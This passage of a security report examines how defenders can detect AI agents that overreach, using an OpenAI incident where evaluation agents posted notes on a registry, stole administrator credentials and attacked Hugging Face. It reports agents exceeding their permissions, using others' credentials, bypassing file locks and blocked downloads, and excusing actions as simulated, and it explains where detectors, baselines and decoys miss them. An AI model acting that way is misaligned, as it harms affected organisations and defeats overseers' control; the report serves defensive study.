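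Others object that the language of attack hides why the incident happened. The research firm Forrester argues that "intent matters more than the techniques used", because the models were trying to solve an evaluation. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* urges defenders to control the risk of autonomous systems acting outside expected limits. OpenAI's explanation includes impossible tasks, highly persistent models and messages from other agents, none of which can be fixed by patching a server. An operator can remove broken tasks, change what training rewards and give an agent an acceptable way to stop, but defenders don't have these options with a criminal.

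Intent also matters in law. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the internet in 1988. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. But a court would judge the intentions of the people at OpenAI, not what the agents were trying to do.

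OpenAI's response before the July intrusion shows the risk in each position. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the registry as a message board and a way to reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI does not explain this advice. The activity probably seemed less urgent because staff knew it came from the company's own test, although they would have treated the same activity from an outsider as an emergency.

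When the registry failed about a week later, OpenAI replaced the server and closed the flaw, much as it would have done after an intrusion. But it restarted its hacking evaluations, which still included impossible tasks, and agents soon had a new message board.

It therefore makes sense to judge an incident's urgency by what the agent has done and can reach, and to look at its task and training when deciding how to prevent a repeat. An organisation that sees the agent only from outside, as Hugging Face did, has little choice but to treat it as an intruder. The operator can do more if it records the agent's instructions, the credentials the agent received and what was blocking its task alongside the list of ATT&CK techniques.

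## Detecting movement from chains of logins and credentials

A single login rarely shows that anything is wrong. Suppose a server's log records a login to Bob's account with the correct credential. The entry would be the same whether Bob logged in himself or someone found his credential on another machine and used it from there. It becomes suspicious once a defender knows that the login came from a machine that someone had logged in to from Alice's laptop an hour earlier, and that Bob had not used that machine for a week.

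The simplest detectors count how often each pair of machines connects and flag the rare pairs, according to the review in *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025). But legitimate users often make rare connections too. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) studied 15 months of logins at the file storage company Dropbox. Flagging every connection with no recent history would have produced more than 24,000 alerts, about 1,600 a month. Many of those connections came from engineers on call, new employees and people back from a long holiday.

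The detector Hopper looks for two things an intruder usually has to do: switch to somebody else's credential and reach a machine that the original user could not. It ignores most rare logins.

### How Hopper follows a path

Hopper works through the log in four steps:

1. It links logins into paths. Two logins belong together if the first ended on the machine where the second began, and came no more than 24 hours earlier. Dropbox ended remote sessions after 24 hours.
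2. It infers who began the path. If the first machine is a laptop, Hopper assumes its owner did. If it is a server, Hopper takes the account used in the first login.
3. It looks for a login under a different account from the one before.
4. It checks whether the path reaches a machine that the person who began it had not used in the past 30 days. This is a rough substitute for knowing which machines the person has permission to use.

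For example, suppose somebody on Alice's laptop logs in to server Y as Alice, and then from Y to server Z as Bob. If Alice's login is the only one to Y in the past 24 hours, the change of credential is clear. Hopper then raises an alert if Alice has never accessed Z before.

If Bob logged in to Y that morning, he may simply have continued to Z himself. The log fits both stories, so Hopper scores how unusual the suspicious one would be. It uses three counts from the past 30 days:

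- the number of days with the path's rarest connection before the change of credential
- the number of days with its rarest connection from the change onwards
- the number of days on which any path joined the first machine to the last.

For each count, Hopper works out the share of past paths with a higher number, and multiplies the three shares:

score = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃

A path rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on the three counts scores about 0.92, and one rarer than half of them on each count scores 0.125. If a past login had ten possible histories, each is weighted as a tenth of a path, so busy servers don't dominate the comparison.

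Analysts decide how many of these alerts they can review a day. If they choose five, Hopper alerts on an ambiguous path when it ranks among the 150 most suspicious of the past 30 days.

### Results at Dropbox

The data contained about 784 million successful logins by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines. Most, such as the logins Windows records when someone prints a document, gave nobody any useful access. After removing these and those from routine automation, Ho and colleagues had about 3.5 million left.

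Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in this period, so the researchers added 326 simulated attacks to the log. The attacks began on the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees. Some spread as widely as possible, some stopped once they reached a machine that the employee couldn't use, and others targeted a high-value server. In the stealthiest version, the intruder followed only connections that real users had made before and used only credentials whose owners had recently logged in to the same machine. The data also included one exercise by Dropbox's own red team.

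Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5%) and produced about nine false alerts a day. An earlier detector that evaluates each login separately produced nearly eight times as many false alerts when detecting the same number of attacks.

Hopper missed 18 attacks. It missed nine because the company's records had the wrong owner or type for a machine. The other nine were stealthy attacks along well-used connections, which Hopper would have found with a limit of 11 alerts a day for ambiguous paths instead of five.

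The detection rate probably overstates Hopper's performance, because the researchers who designed Hopper also wrote the simulations, and one type of simulated attack ended exactly when it met Hopper's definition of new access. The red team's attack is more independent evidence, because the researchers had finished designing Hopper before they looked at it, but there was only one such attack. Hopper ranked it as the most suspicious path of the day. The number of false alerts is the most reliable result, since it comes from 13 months of real work.

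Dropbox also restricted its employees' access carefully. Ho and colleagues warn that Hopper would do worse where many people have broad access, because an intruder there may never need a second credential.

### Learning which connections are normal

Other detectors learn how a network usually behaves and flag connections they would not have predicted. *EULER* (King and Huang, 2022) presents a well-known one, which divides the log into short periods and draws a graph of the connections in each. These graphs contain only connections that were actually made, while the reachability graph contains every route an intruder could take.

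King and Huang give an example of what the order of events can reveal. Bob normally logs in to his computer, which then contacts a shared drive. One day the computer contacts the drive although Bob hasn't logged in. The missing login makes the connection suspicious, but a search for rare connections would miss it because this computer contacts the drive regularly.

Euler uses two neural networks. The first turns each snapshot into a list of numbers for every user and machine, summarising what it connected to. The second combines these summaries over time. If **z**ᵤ and **z**ᵥ are the resulting lists for *u* and *v*, the estimated probability of a connection between them in a later snapshot is

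*P*(*u*, *v*) = σ(**z**ᵤ · **z**ᵥ)

The dot multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and σ converts the sum into a probability. Euler flags an observed connection if its estimated probability was below a chosen threshold.

King and Huang tested it on logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover 58 days on a real network. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) counts about 1.65 billion events and 12,425 users in this dataset and calls it the definitive testing ground for research on lateral movement. A red team attacked the network during the first 30 days, and the dataset labels some of the team's logins.

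Published results on this data look much better than they should. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, retested Euler and two other detectors for ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. King and Huang had kept only logins that used NTLM, one of several Windows login protocols. The red team happened to use NTLM, so this filter removed many harmless logins and none of the labelled attacks. A defender would not know in advance which protocol an intruder would use. Larroche restored the other remote logins, so the data contained 702 malicious events among about 370 million.

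| Detector | Ranking score, published | Ranking score, retested | Average precision, published | Average precision, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 99.12% | 97.97% | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Argus | 99.83% | 98.44% | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| Pikachu | 94% | 78.28% | Not published | 0.00% |

The ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious login as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Average precision is closer to an analyst's experience because it measures the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over every threshold from catching a few attacks to catching all of them. Euler still ranks logins well, but harmless logins outnumber malicious ones by about half a million to one, so its average precision is 0.02%, which is like one correct alert in 5,000.

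A second stage of alerting might recover some of this loss. A longer version of *Euler* (King and Huang, 2023) reported that adding more advanced alerting to the model raised precision from 24.3% to 98.6%. Larroche tested the detector without that stage. But King and Huang probably measured the improvement on their easier selection of logins, so it would be unwise to expect precision near 98.6% in practice.

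The Los Alamos data has limits that retesting detectors cannot fix. Almost all the labelled logins come from one machine in one simulated intrusion, and the labels are incomplete. They also don't distinguish lateral movement from logins made for other purposes. A detector that finds half of the labelled logins has not found half of all intrusions, as Larroche points out, and a single good alert might be enough for an analyst to uncover the rest. The low precision figures may therefore make detectors look somewhat worse than a defender would find them in practice. The dataset also dates from 2015, long before anyone ran thousands of AI agents in containers.

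Larroche's results on a second dataset, from a network simulated for the US defence research agency DARPA, are no more encouraging. When he separated lateral movement from noisier activity such as scanning, Euler's ranking score on lateral movement alone was about 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Argus, which *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* had called the state of the art a year earlier, scored 43%.

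Newer detectors use techniques from language models. *CyberGFM* (2026) takes random walks through the network graph, treats each as a sentence and trains a model to fill in missing words. Larroche, who did not test it, concluded in July that detecting lateral movement "remains an open problem". His stricter test seems a more important advance than any recent detector.

### Applying login paths to agents

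Hopper's central idea suits overreaching agents fairly well. An agent that tries to leave its sandbox often needs a credential it was not given, even if its goal is harmless. Hopper can also examine each login as it arrives, as accurately as at the end of the day, which matters when agents move in seconds.

Its details fit agents badly, though. Ho and colleagues designed it for intruders who move by hand, and they kept false alerts low by ignoring the kind of activity that agents produce:

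- Hopper drops frequent automated logins once the security team approves the list. At Dropbox, about 30 automated connections accounted for more than 16 million logins.
- It ignores a single login from any machine less than a week old. A sandbox that exists for one run is always less than a week old.
- It ignores single logins to approved service accounts that have been active from more than ten machines, a good description of a credential shared by many runs.
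- It compares a path with what its first user did in the past 30 days. A new run has no past, so every machine is new to it.

Defenders could change these rules to compare a run with the list of systems its operator gave it access to, instead of with a 30-day history. This would also be a more direct test of what Hopper is designed to detect. They could also add failed logins, which Hopper leaves out but agents produce in large numbers.

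Shared credentials are harder to fix. In an invented example, three runs install packages from one registry using the same reader token. Their requests pass through a common gateway, so they reach the registry from one network address. Run 2 obtains an administrator token through a flaw, much as OpenAI's agents did in June. That token also works on a cluster, and a maintenance job legitimately uses the same administrator account.

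| Time | From | To | Log with shared credentials | Log with an identity for each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Maintenance machine | Registry | Administrator | Maintenance job, as administrator |
| 09:10 | Gateway | Registry | Reader | Run 1, as reader |
| 09:11 | Gateway | Registry | Reader | Run 2, as reader |
| 09:12 | Gateway | Registry | Reader | Run 3, as reader |
| 09:20 | Gateway | Registry | Administrator | Run 2, as administrator |
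| 09:25 | Registry | Cluster | Administrator | Run 2, as administrator |

With shared credentials, the cluster login at 09:25 could follow from any of the five logins to the registry. Three of them used the reader account, so a path through any of those would involve a change of credential. The other two already used the administrator account. Hopper would therefore treat the path as ambiguous. It might still raise an alert if logins from the registry to the cluster are rare, but the alert could not identify the run responsible.

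A defender might notice at 09:20 that an administrator token had come from the sandboxes' gateway. That alert would be useful, but any of the three runs could still be the source, and in practice there may be thousands of runs.

If each run has its own identity, the defender can see the change at 09:20. Run 2 had a reader's rights nine minutes earlier and now has an administrator's rights, which nobody gave it. The defender can stop run 2 before it reaches the cluster and leave the other two runs alone.

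Separate identities also avoid a problem that Ho and colleagues call path explosion. Hopper has to treat every recent login to a machine as a possible origin of each login from it. This worked at Dropbox because more than 90% of machines received logins from ten others or fewer. A package registry receives logins from many more. If 1,200 runs log in to it from their own sandboxes, each login from the registry has at least 1,200 possible origins. If the registry then logs in to another shared server under 50 different accounts, a login from that server has 60,000. With a record of which run began each request, there is no need to infer the origin.

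Such a record would also help with long delays. Ho and colleagues describe malware that waits on a shared server for more than 24 hours, until Hopper no longer links its next login to the earlier ones. OpenAI's agents did something similar without planning to, when one run left a signing key in the registry's cache and another used it six days later. But when Ho and colleagues doubled the period over which Hopper links logins to 48 hours, its detection rate fell from 94.5% to 89.9% with about the same number of false alerts.

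### An identity for each run

Software engineers can already give each running program a workload identity, which is a name and the means to prove it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. Its authors, who work for AWS, Okta, OpenAI and three other companies, wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A working group there has since adopted the proposal and replaced the draft with its own version, according to the draft's status page.

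Under the proposal, every agent has exactly one identifier and a credential tied to a secret cryptographic key. An agent proves its identity by using the key, so another agent can't impersonate it by copying its identifier from a log. In the example above, each run would prove its own identity whenever it presented any other token, so the registry could record that run 2 was using an administrator's token.

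Credentials should also expire quickly. The operator's systems issue new ones automatically, and can check that the agent and its environment are still in order before each renewal. The draft calls permanent API keys an "antipattern" because anyone who has a copy can use them and they are hard to replace. Short lifetimes limit what one run can leave behind for another. They don't help if an agent steals the key that signs the tokens, because it can then make new ones, perhaps in another run's name.

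Requests often pass through several services, and each step can hide who began them. The draft addresses this by recording delegation. An agent's access token names both the agent and the user it is working for. When one service needs another to complete the request, it exchanges this token for a transaction token, which is valid only for that transaction and carries a unique number. Kasselman and colleagues warn services against passing on the tokens they receive, because this makes theft and lateral movement easier.

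The draft also requires logs to include the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the transaction number. With these records, a defender could look up a path that Hopper has to infer.

This works only if each service requests tokens on behalf of the run it is acting for. In the example, the last entry names run 2 because the registry did so. If run 2 had taken over the registry and used a permanent key stored there, the cluster would have recorded the login as the registry's. A cluster that accepts permanent keys as well as transaction tokens therefore gives agents a way to act without being named in the record.

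Agents can also lend each other their identities. OpenAI's agents shared credentials on their message board, and an agent that can read its own key could post that key too. Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. This is difficult to ensure when the model can run commands in the container that holds them. Operators could keep the key in a gateway outside the sandbox, which would add the run's identity to each request. A run could still make requests on behalf of other runs, but the log would correctly show which run had made them.

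It is also unclear what counts as one agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for views on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on its task. For detecting movement between systems, each run should have its own identity. If a company starts a thousand copies of its "research agent" under one fixed identity, its logs will be no more informative than logs of a shared token.

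NIST has not yet settled the two questions that matter most here, what to identify and how to record delegation. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still collecting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the centre's term there for AI). Some NIST staff already lean towards temporary identities. NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that agents need their own unique identifiers and that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. It also warns that sharing credentials creates gaps in accountability.

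In *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, Sweeney (2026) is less confident that existing standards are enough. OAuth, a common standard for granting access, requires software to register in advance, which an agent started on demand cannot do. Sweeney also finds no standard way to narrow an agent's rights when it passes part of its work to another. The registration problem seems manageable inside one company, because the system that starts a sandbox can create an identity at the same time. It is more serious when agents from one organisation use another's services.

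Separate identities are of little use if a service also accepts anonymous requests, as OpenAI's rebuilt registry did, so operators have to block those requests too.

### Overreach that leaves no trail of logins

Login paths don't show when an agent overreaches inside a single system. The agent that used its browser's administrator rights to change the time on a post never logged in anywhere else. Some movement between systems also involves no login. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's workers by uploading a dataset that the workers opened. Ho and colleagues' detector does not cover such moves, because they explicitly assume that each move produces a login it can see.

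This method also cannot detect notes left in a shared store. On OpenAI's registry, a detector like Hopper would have had no change of credential to find until agents obtained administrator rights on 26 June, more than six weeks after the first note. If each run had had its own identity, investigators could at least have established which run wrote each note and which runs read it. They would still have needed another reason to look, because runs that install the same packages routinely read the same files.

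The hardest case is an agent that misuses a credential it rightly holds. A support agent that refunds the wrong customer uses the correct account, the correct system and a tool its operator provided, so every field in the log can be accurate. One reader of NIST's post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Kasselman and colleagues also leave part of this problem aside. They say that somebody has to translate an agent's task into the access it needs, but they don't say how.

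Narrower credentials can make some of this misuse detectable. If the support agent's token covers refunds of up to $50 on one customer's account, the agent needs another token to issue a larger refund or to refund a different customer. It must either request one, which creates a record, or use one it finds elsewhere, which is the change of credential that Hopper looks for. A $40 refund that the customer never asked for would still go unnoticed.

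## Behaviour rules, baselines and decoys

Defenders also watch what programs do on a machine, to catch intrusions that login paths don't reveal. They can look for known techniques or for departures from normal activity. They can also plant decoys, which are fake credentials, files or services that trigger an alert when used.

### Rules for known techniques

A behaviour rule describes an event that intruders often cause but ordinary software rarely does. Monitoring software compares each record of activity with the rule and, if they match, raises an alert or blocks the action. For example, a web server seldom has a reason to open a command line, so a common rule flags any web server that opens one. The rule works whichever flaw let the intruder in, even one that defenders don't know about yet.

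Elastic went through the public accounts of the July intrusion at Hugging Face and listed the rules it already offers for each stage. The table pairs some of these rules with the agents' steps.

| What the agents did | What the rule looks for | Where the records come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a command on a worker | A server program that starts a command line or a download tool | The worker |
| Collected credentials there | A search for secrets among a program's settings | The worker |
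| Obtained a token for the storage driver | A request for a service account's token | The cluster's audit log |
| Took over the machine under a worker | A new container with unusual rights or access to the machine's disk | The cluster's audit log |
| Read the cluster's secrets | One account reading many secrets in quick succession | The cluster's audit log |
| Tried out cloud credentials | An account that asks the cloud provider for its own identity for the first time | The cloud provider's log |

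This is a vendor's analysis of a past incident, and Elastic did not run its rules on Hugging Face's own records. A match between a rule and a published description doesn't prove that the rule would have fired, or show how often it fires on an ordinary day. Elastic does not claim complete coverage, particularly of agents whose software is designed to evade its rules.

When the agents first got a worker to return its credentials, the worker opened the files itself, so no new program started. A rule about unexpected command lines would not have matched anything until the agents ran their first command, more than eleven hours later. A rule about reading sensitive files might have caught the earlier step, although workers have to read some of those files to do their job.

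Two alerts at OpenAI are better evidence, because they came from live monitoring of real agents. The first, on 27 June, was for a port sweep, in which a program contacts many network services to see which ones answer. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related requests from the registry's accounts, which led staff to the agents taking over the company's cluster. Both alerts were correct but late. By the June alert, the agents had been administrators of the registry for a day, and by the July alert, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days.

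None of these rules depends on intent. A container with access to a machine's whole disk gives its creator control of that machine, whether the creator wants to steal data or pass a test. Rules written to detect intruders can therefore be adapted to agents more easily than most other detectors, at least where the agent breaks the access rules.

### When ordinary agents trigger the rules

Coding agents now set off rules meant for intruders, as administrators always have. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) analyses a week of alerts from Windows computers in June 2026, limited to programs that a coding agent had started directly or indirectly. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the hits that led to a block, and rules against running suspicious programs for 28.8%.

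The most common credential rule flags programs that decrypt the logins stored in a browser. One popular add-on for coding agents does this so that an agent can work in the user's browser. Sophos thinks this is almost certainly harmless, but that the rule should still flag it.

In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from Python's official website using a Windows certificate management tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. Sophos' software blocked several attempts, so the agent switched to a second tool that intruders also often misuse, and the software blocked that too. Trying another route after being blocked used to be a fairly good sign of a human intruder. It now looks like weak evidence on a developer's laptop, though it may still be useful evidence in a sandbox whose operator knows which routes a task requires.

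Sophos calls its data a first pass and says the shift is not large yet. Its percentages show which rules agents trigger but not how often, so nobody can work out a false-alarm rate from them.

Even a full investigation may not settle what an agent was doing. On 23 July, programs running under Claude Code on a developer's Mac sent a username and password to a temporary public web address. They also opened a path from the internet to an application on the laptop and installed helpers to keep it open. Elastic examined the session, which had triggered several rules, and found that the records were consistent with a developer using an agent to manage a private dashboard, but also with something more serious. It recommends recording both interpretations and keeping such alerts switched on.

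An alert is easier to interpret if somebody has told the agent what is off limits. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had another model simulate the user and the computer from there. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Each of the three models made the file writable or got round the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 runs. A detection rule for this behaviour would fire in almost every run, and some of the agents may have taken the lock for a mistake.

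Lim and Neo then added a project instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting round the lock, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 runs. With the instruction in place, an alert about a changed lock would have pointed to a real violation.

Exempting trusted programs and accounts from monitoring reduces the noise, but it can also hide an attacker who takes one over. The storage driver's account at Hugging Face needed broad rights for everyday work, so an operator might reasonably tell the monitoring software to ignore it. Anyone who then stole the driver's token would get the exemption along with the rights. Elastic advises adjusting the rules for routine activity, such as repeated package installations, but keeping alerts for serious outcomes, such as collecting credentials or contacting unusual destinations, even when an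 approved agent caused them.

Rules also depend on somebody foreseeing the behaviour. Before May 2026, few people would have written a rule against leaving notes on a package registry. After the first message board, a defender could have written one against agents adding files to the registry, but the second board used folder names. A broader rule against any unexpected change to the registry by an account meant only for installing packages might have caught both.

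### What counts as normal

A baseline describes normal activity, usually for one user, machine or account. The detector flags whatever departs from it, so nobody has to foresee the technique. The defenders in CISA's 2024 report noticed the testers on their configuration server this way.

Baselines seem especially suited to detecting insiders, who don't need to break in. The CERT Insider Threat Center at Carnegie Mellon University warns that insiders can get past security measures "through legitimate means" and that organisations need a different strategy for them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers people who use their authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so the definition doesn't require bad intent.

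CERT has also studied unintentional insiders. It defines one as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access and who, without malicious intent, causes harm or makes serious harm much more likely. An overreaching agent can meet every part of this definition except being a person. But the causes differ. One of CERT's categories covers employees who fall for an outsider's phishing, and they resemble a hijacked agent more than an overreaching one. Many of OpenAI's agents were neither tricked nor careless, and knew that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task.

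The most useful idea to borrow from this research may be to study causes. *Unintentional Insider Threat Contributing Factors Observables and Mitigation Strategies*, a paper on CERT's work, examines what leads to such incidents and how organisations might prevent them. Operators of AI agents already know some of the contributing factors, such as tasks no model has ever solved and very large reasoning budgets. They could watch runs with these factors more closely from the start, before anything unusual happens.

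#### Unusual and unwanted activity

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson set out the main objection to baselines in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. Network activity also varies so much that many unusual events are harmless, and analysts have to spend time investigating every false alarm.

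A short calculation shows how quickly false alarms add up. Let *r* be the share of runs that overreach, *d* the share of those runs that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are correct is

precision = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs overreach, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so its precision is about 8%. If 400 of the runs overreach, the same detector produces 360 correct alerts and 96 false ones, so its precision is 79%.

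Overreach can be roughly that common, judging by how many agents used OpenAI's main message board in July. That should help the defender, but a detector that learns its baseline from the same runs may by then treat posting on the board as normal.

The same thing can happen gradually during training. A baseline that keeps updating would come to treat a rise in probing, like the one OpenAI found, as normal. A fixed baseline would flag the rise, but it would also flag the many harmless new habits that models acquire. Changing an agent's instructions or tools can also shift its behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

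It is also unclear whose history to use as the baseline. A new run has no history, and while a service account may have a long one, if thousands of runs share the account, its normal activity includes nearly everything any of them does. Some of Elastic's rules flag first-time events, such as a key appearing at an unfamiliar address. Such events could occur all day on a platform that starts a new container for every run.

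#### Grouping runs by task

Stanford lecture slides that draw on Sommer and Paxson's paper recommend narrowing what a detector has to cover and combining measurements over suitable intervals. For agents, the obvious way to do this is to compare runs with similar tasks. In an invented example, 500 agents fill in spreadsheets, and nearly all contact the package registry fewer than ten times, but one contacts it 4,000 times. That number stands out in this group, though it might be unremarkable among agents that build large programs.

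Grouping runs probably helps when only one goes wrong, but it helps much less when the task pushes every run in the same direction. On OpenAI's message board, agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. If a detector compared only runs on the same impossible task, many of them might be probing the registry, and the outlier could be the agent that reported the problem and stopped.

Operators can partly solve this problem by choosing the comparison themselves. They could have people review a sample of runs from each kind of task and use only the acceptable ones as the baseline. They could also compare whole groups of runs, so that a sudden rise in the share writing to the registry would raise an alert even if no single run looked odd compared with the others. Reviewing enough runs takes work, and operators have to repeat it for each new model.

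A baseline for the shared service may be easier to maintain than one for the agents, because a registry's job stays much the same when the models change. A record of how many new entries the registry normally receives, and from which kinds of account, might have exposed both message boards at OpenAI. A baseline for network traffic might help in the same way, and OpenAI now plans to monitor traffic volume on approved connections.

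### Decoys

Decoys include fake machines, often called honeypots, and fake credentials, called honeytokens or canaries. A decoy has no legitimate use, so in principle any contact with it deserves attention, and the defender doesn't need a list of attack techniques or a history of normal behaviour.

The best experiment on how decoys affect human intruders is the Tularosa Study. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses its results for 123 professional red team testers. Each worked alone for a day on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. About half of the testers also had 50 decoys on their network, which looked like real machines in a scan but could not be broken into. Some testers in each group were warned that the network might contain deception.

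Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. More than half of their commands that contained a network address included a decoy's address. Each aimed commands at about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for testers without decoys.

The decoys were still useful against testers who had been warned. These testers touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for the others, apparently because some went looking for the deception. But they were less likely to try logging in to a decoy (11 did, compared with 22 of the unwarned testers). One tester identified some decoys but also mistook several real machines for fakes.

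These results are strong but come from favourable conditions. Half the machines were decoys, so anybody who scanned the network was bound to touch one. The simulated network also had no ordinary users, so the study could not measure how often they would trigger alerts by mistake. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect few false alarms because nobody has a reason to use a decoy, but that assumption is the one most in doubt for AI agents.

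#### Tests with AI agents

An agent that already has a way forward may never look at a decoy. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a small web service with a debugging page that leaked the key to some protected records. Decoys nearby included a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, a small language model told to get the records found the real key and downloaded the records in six requests, without touching any of the decoys.

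Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the debugging page itself and ran an even smaller model 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Debugging page | Runs that got the records | Runs that the service cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| No longer exists | 0 | 0 |
| Shows a fake key | 0 | 19 |

The records were safe only because the leak had been removed. The fake key added an alert and let the service cut off the agent that had used it. That agent might otherwise have tried something else. In a later exercise with several agents, the service cut off three of them 39 to 59 seconds after showing them the fake key, and the others kept their access.

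The sample is small, and a leading model might behave differently. Ghifiardi also told the agents in the 60 runs where to find both the debugging page and the records. Still, the lesson about placement makes sense for shared infrastructure. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face moved mostly with valid credentials they found along the way, so a decoy machine in a rarely used part of the network might have caught little. A fake key among a cluster's real secrets would have been more likely to expose them.

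Other results are more favourable. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that open and leading commercial models tripped its decoys 100% of the time on its internal test networks. Thinkst sells these decoys, and the announcement does not give the number of trials. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which leaves clues that lead attacking agents to a simulated machine. The paper reports no real break-in on 15 test tasks, with three attempts at each.

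Decoys could fail if agents recognise them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that identified well-known open-source decoys in 19% of cases, and in 97% after its prompt listed what to look for. Agents that share notes could pass such a list around. An unconvincing decoy might even lead to more reckless actions, because Claude Mythos 5 excused some of its own by arguing that the systems were simulated.

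#### Reading a planted credential and using it

Most of the agents in these tests had instructions to attack something, but an agent with an ordinary task may open a decoy while looking for a file it needs. *SNARE* (2026) gave four coding agents the harmless job of moving a database to a new format. All four opened a file of production credentials in the working folder and copied them into other files. The agents should not have copied the credentials, but opening the file could be part of the job. If the credentials had been decoys, an alert triggered by opening the file would have flagged all four agents.

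Using somebody else's credential is much rarer. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a service rejected the agent's own credential while a colleague's valid one was in a nearby file. The agent used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, depending on the model. Lim and Neo did not count merely finding it as misuse. The rate among agents that saw the credential was probably higher, because in some runs the agent never saw it.

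DeepSeek V4 Pro did this most often. In one run it reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, but it switched anyway and submitted the user's work under the colleague's name. When the user objected, it used the colleague's account again to withdraw the submission.

It therefore seems sensible to grade decoy alerts by what the agent did, much as the Tularosa decoys distinguished a scan from an attempted login.

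| What the agent did | Possible innocent reason | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted a decoy machine | It was checking what the network offered | Little, if its task involves the network |
| Opened a file containing a fake credential | It was looking for the project's settings | Little |
| Copied the credential elsewhere | It moved the settings without checking them | Careless handling, possibly overreach |
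| Tried to log in with the credential | It took the credential for its own | Probably overreach |
| Tried it after a service had refused its own | Hardly any | Very probably overreach |

Hacking exercises are an exception, because finding and using credentials may be the task. Even there, the operator can plant a credential for a system outside the exercise.

One of Ghifiardi's own agents shows why the fourth row can be awkward. It had a legitimate job and the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi calls this a false alarm, since the agent was not an attacker. It could also count as a small case of overreach, because the agent was allowed to download the records but nobody had given it that key. Either way, the alert was accurate, and a short block did less damage than ending the task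 would have.

Operators can make the evidence clearer by changing which credentials an agent sees. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs an agent's tools holds the real credentials and the model sees only fakes, so the model has no legitimate reason to repeat any credential in its output. The prototype checks the model's text for leaks but does not cover credentials in its tool calls. That would be an important gap for detecting lateral movement, since agents usually log in through tools.

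Giving each sandbox a different fake credential also helps. If an agent posts one on a message board and another agent uses it a week later, the defender can tell which sandbox it came from, even if the log doesn't show who used it. With a single shared credential, the alert would show only that somebody had found it.

OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" and automated checks that its controls work to its research systems. According to Thinkst, decoys were also among the few recommendations OpenAI made at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. OpenAI's report does not describe the tripwires in detail, perhaps because agents might read it.

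An organisation monitoring its own agents gets better evidence from decoys that simply wait than from decoys that encourage an agent to act. Thinkst's decoy service greets visiting agents, offers to help with their goals and asks them questions. In one demonstration it got an agent to download and run code. This is useful against an intruder's agent, but an organisation that used the same approach on its own agents might cause the overreach it was trying to measure.

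A quiet decoy could have helped even with the first message board, which broke no access rule. OpenAI could have left a file on the registry that looked like another agent's note and contained a fake credential, without asking agents to use it. Agents might have come across the file while installing packages, but only an agent that read the note and decided to act on it would have tried the credential. An alert on that attempt would have left plenty of time to respond before agents gained administrator rights.

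## Comparing an agent's actions with its task and reasoning

An operator knows far more about its own agents than a defender knows about an intruder. The operator has the written task and a transcript of the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests it sends to other programs. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which is called a chain of thought. The defenders facing CISA's testers had none of this information and had to guess the testers' aims from logins and network traffic.

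An operator can use these records to look for overreach directly. The agent that asked for a missing file on OpenAI's package registry in May broke no access rule, but anyone who compared its note with its task could have seen that the task didn't involve contacting other agents.

### How a scope check works

A scope check takes place before an action has any effect:

1. The operator states which systems the agent may use and what it may do there.
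2. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software holds it back.
3. A checker works out what the call would do, and to which files, accounts or machines.
4. The checker compares this with the stated scope.
5. It allows the call, blocks it and tells the agent, or asks a person.

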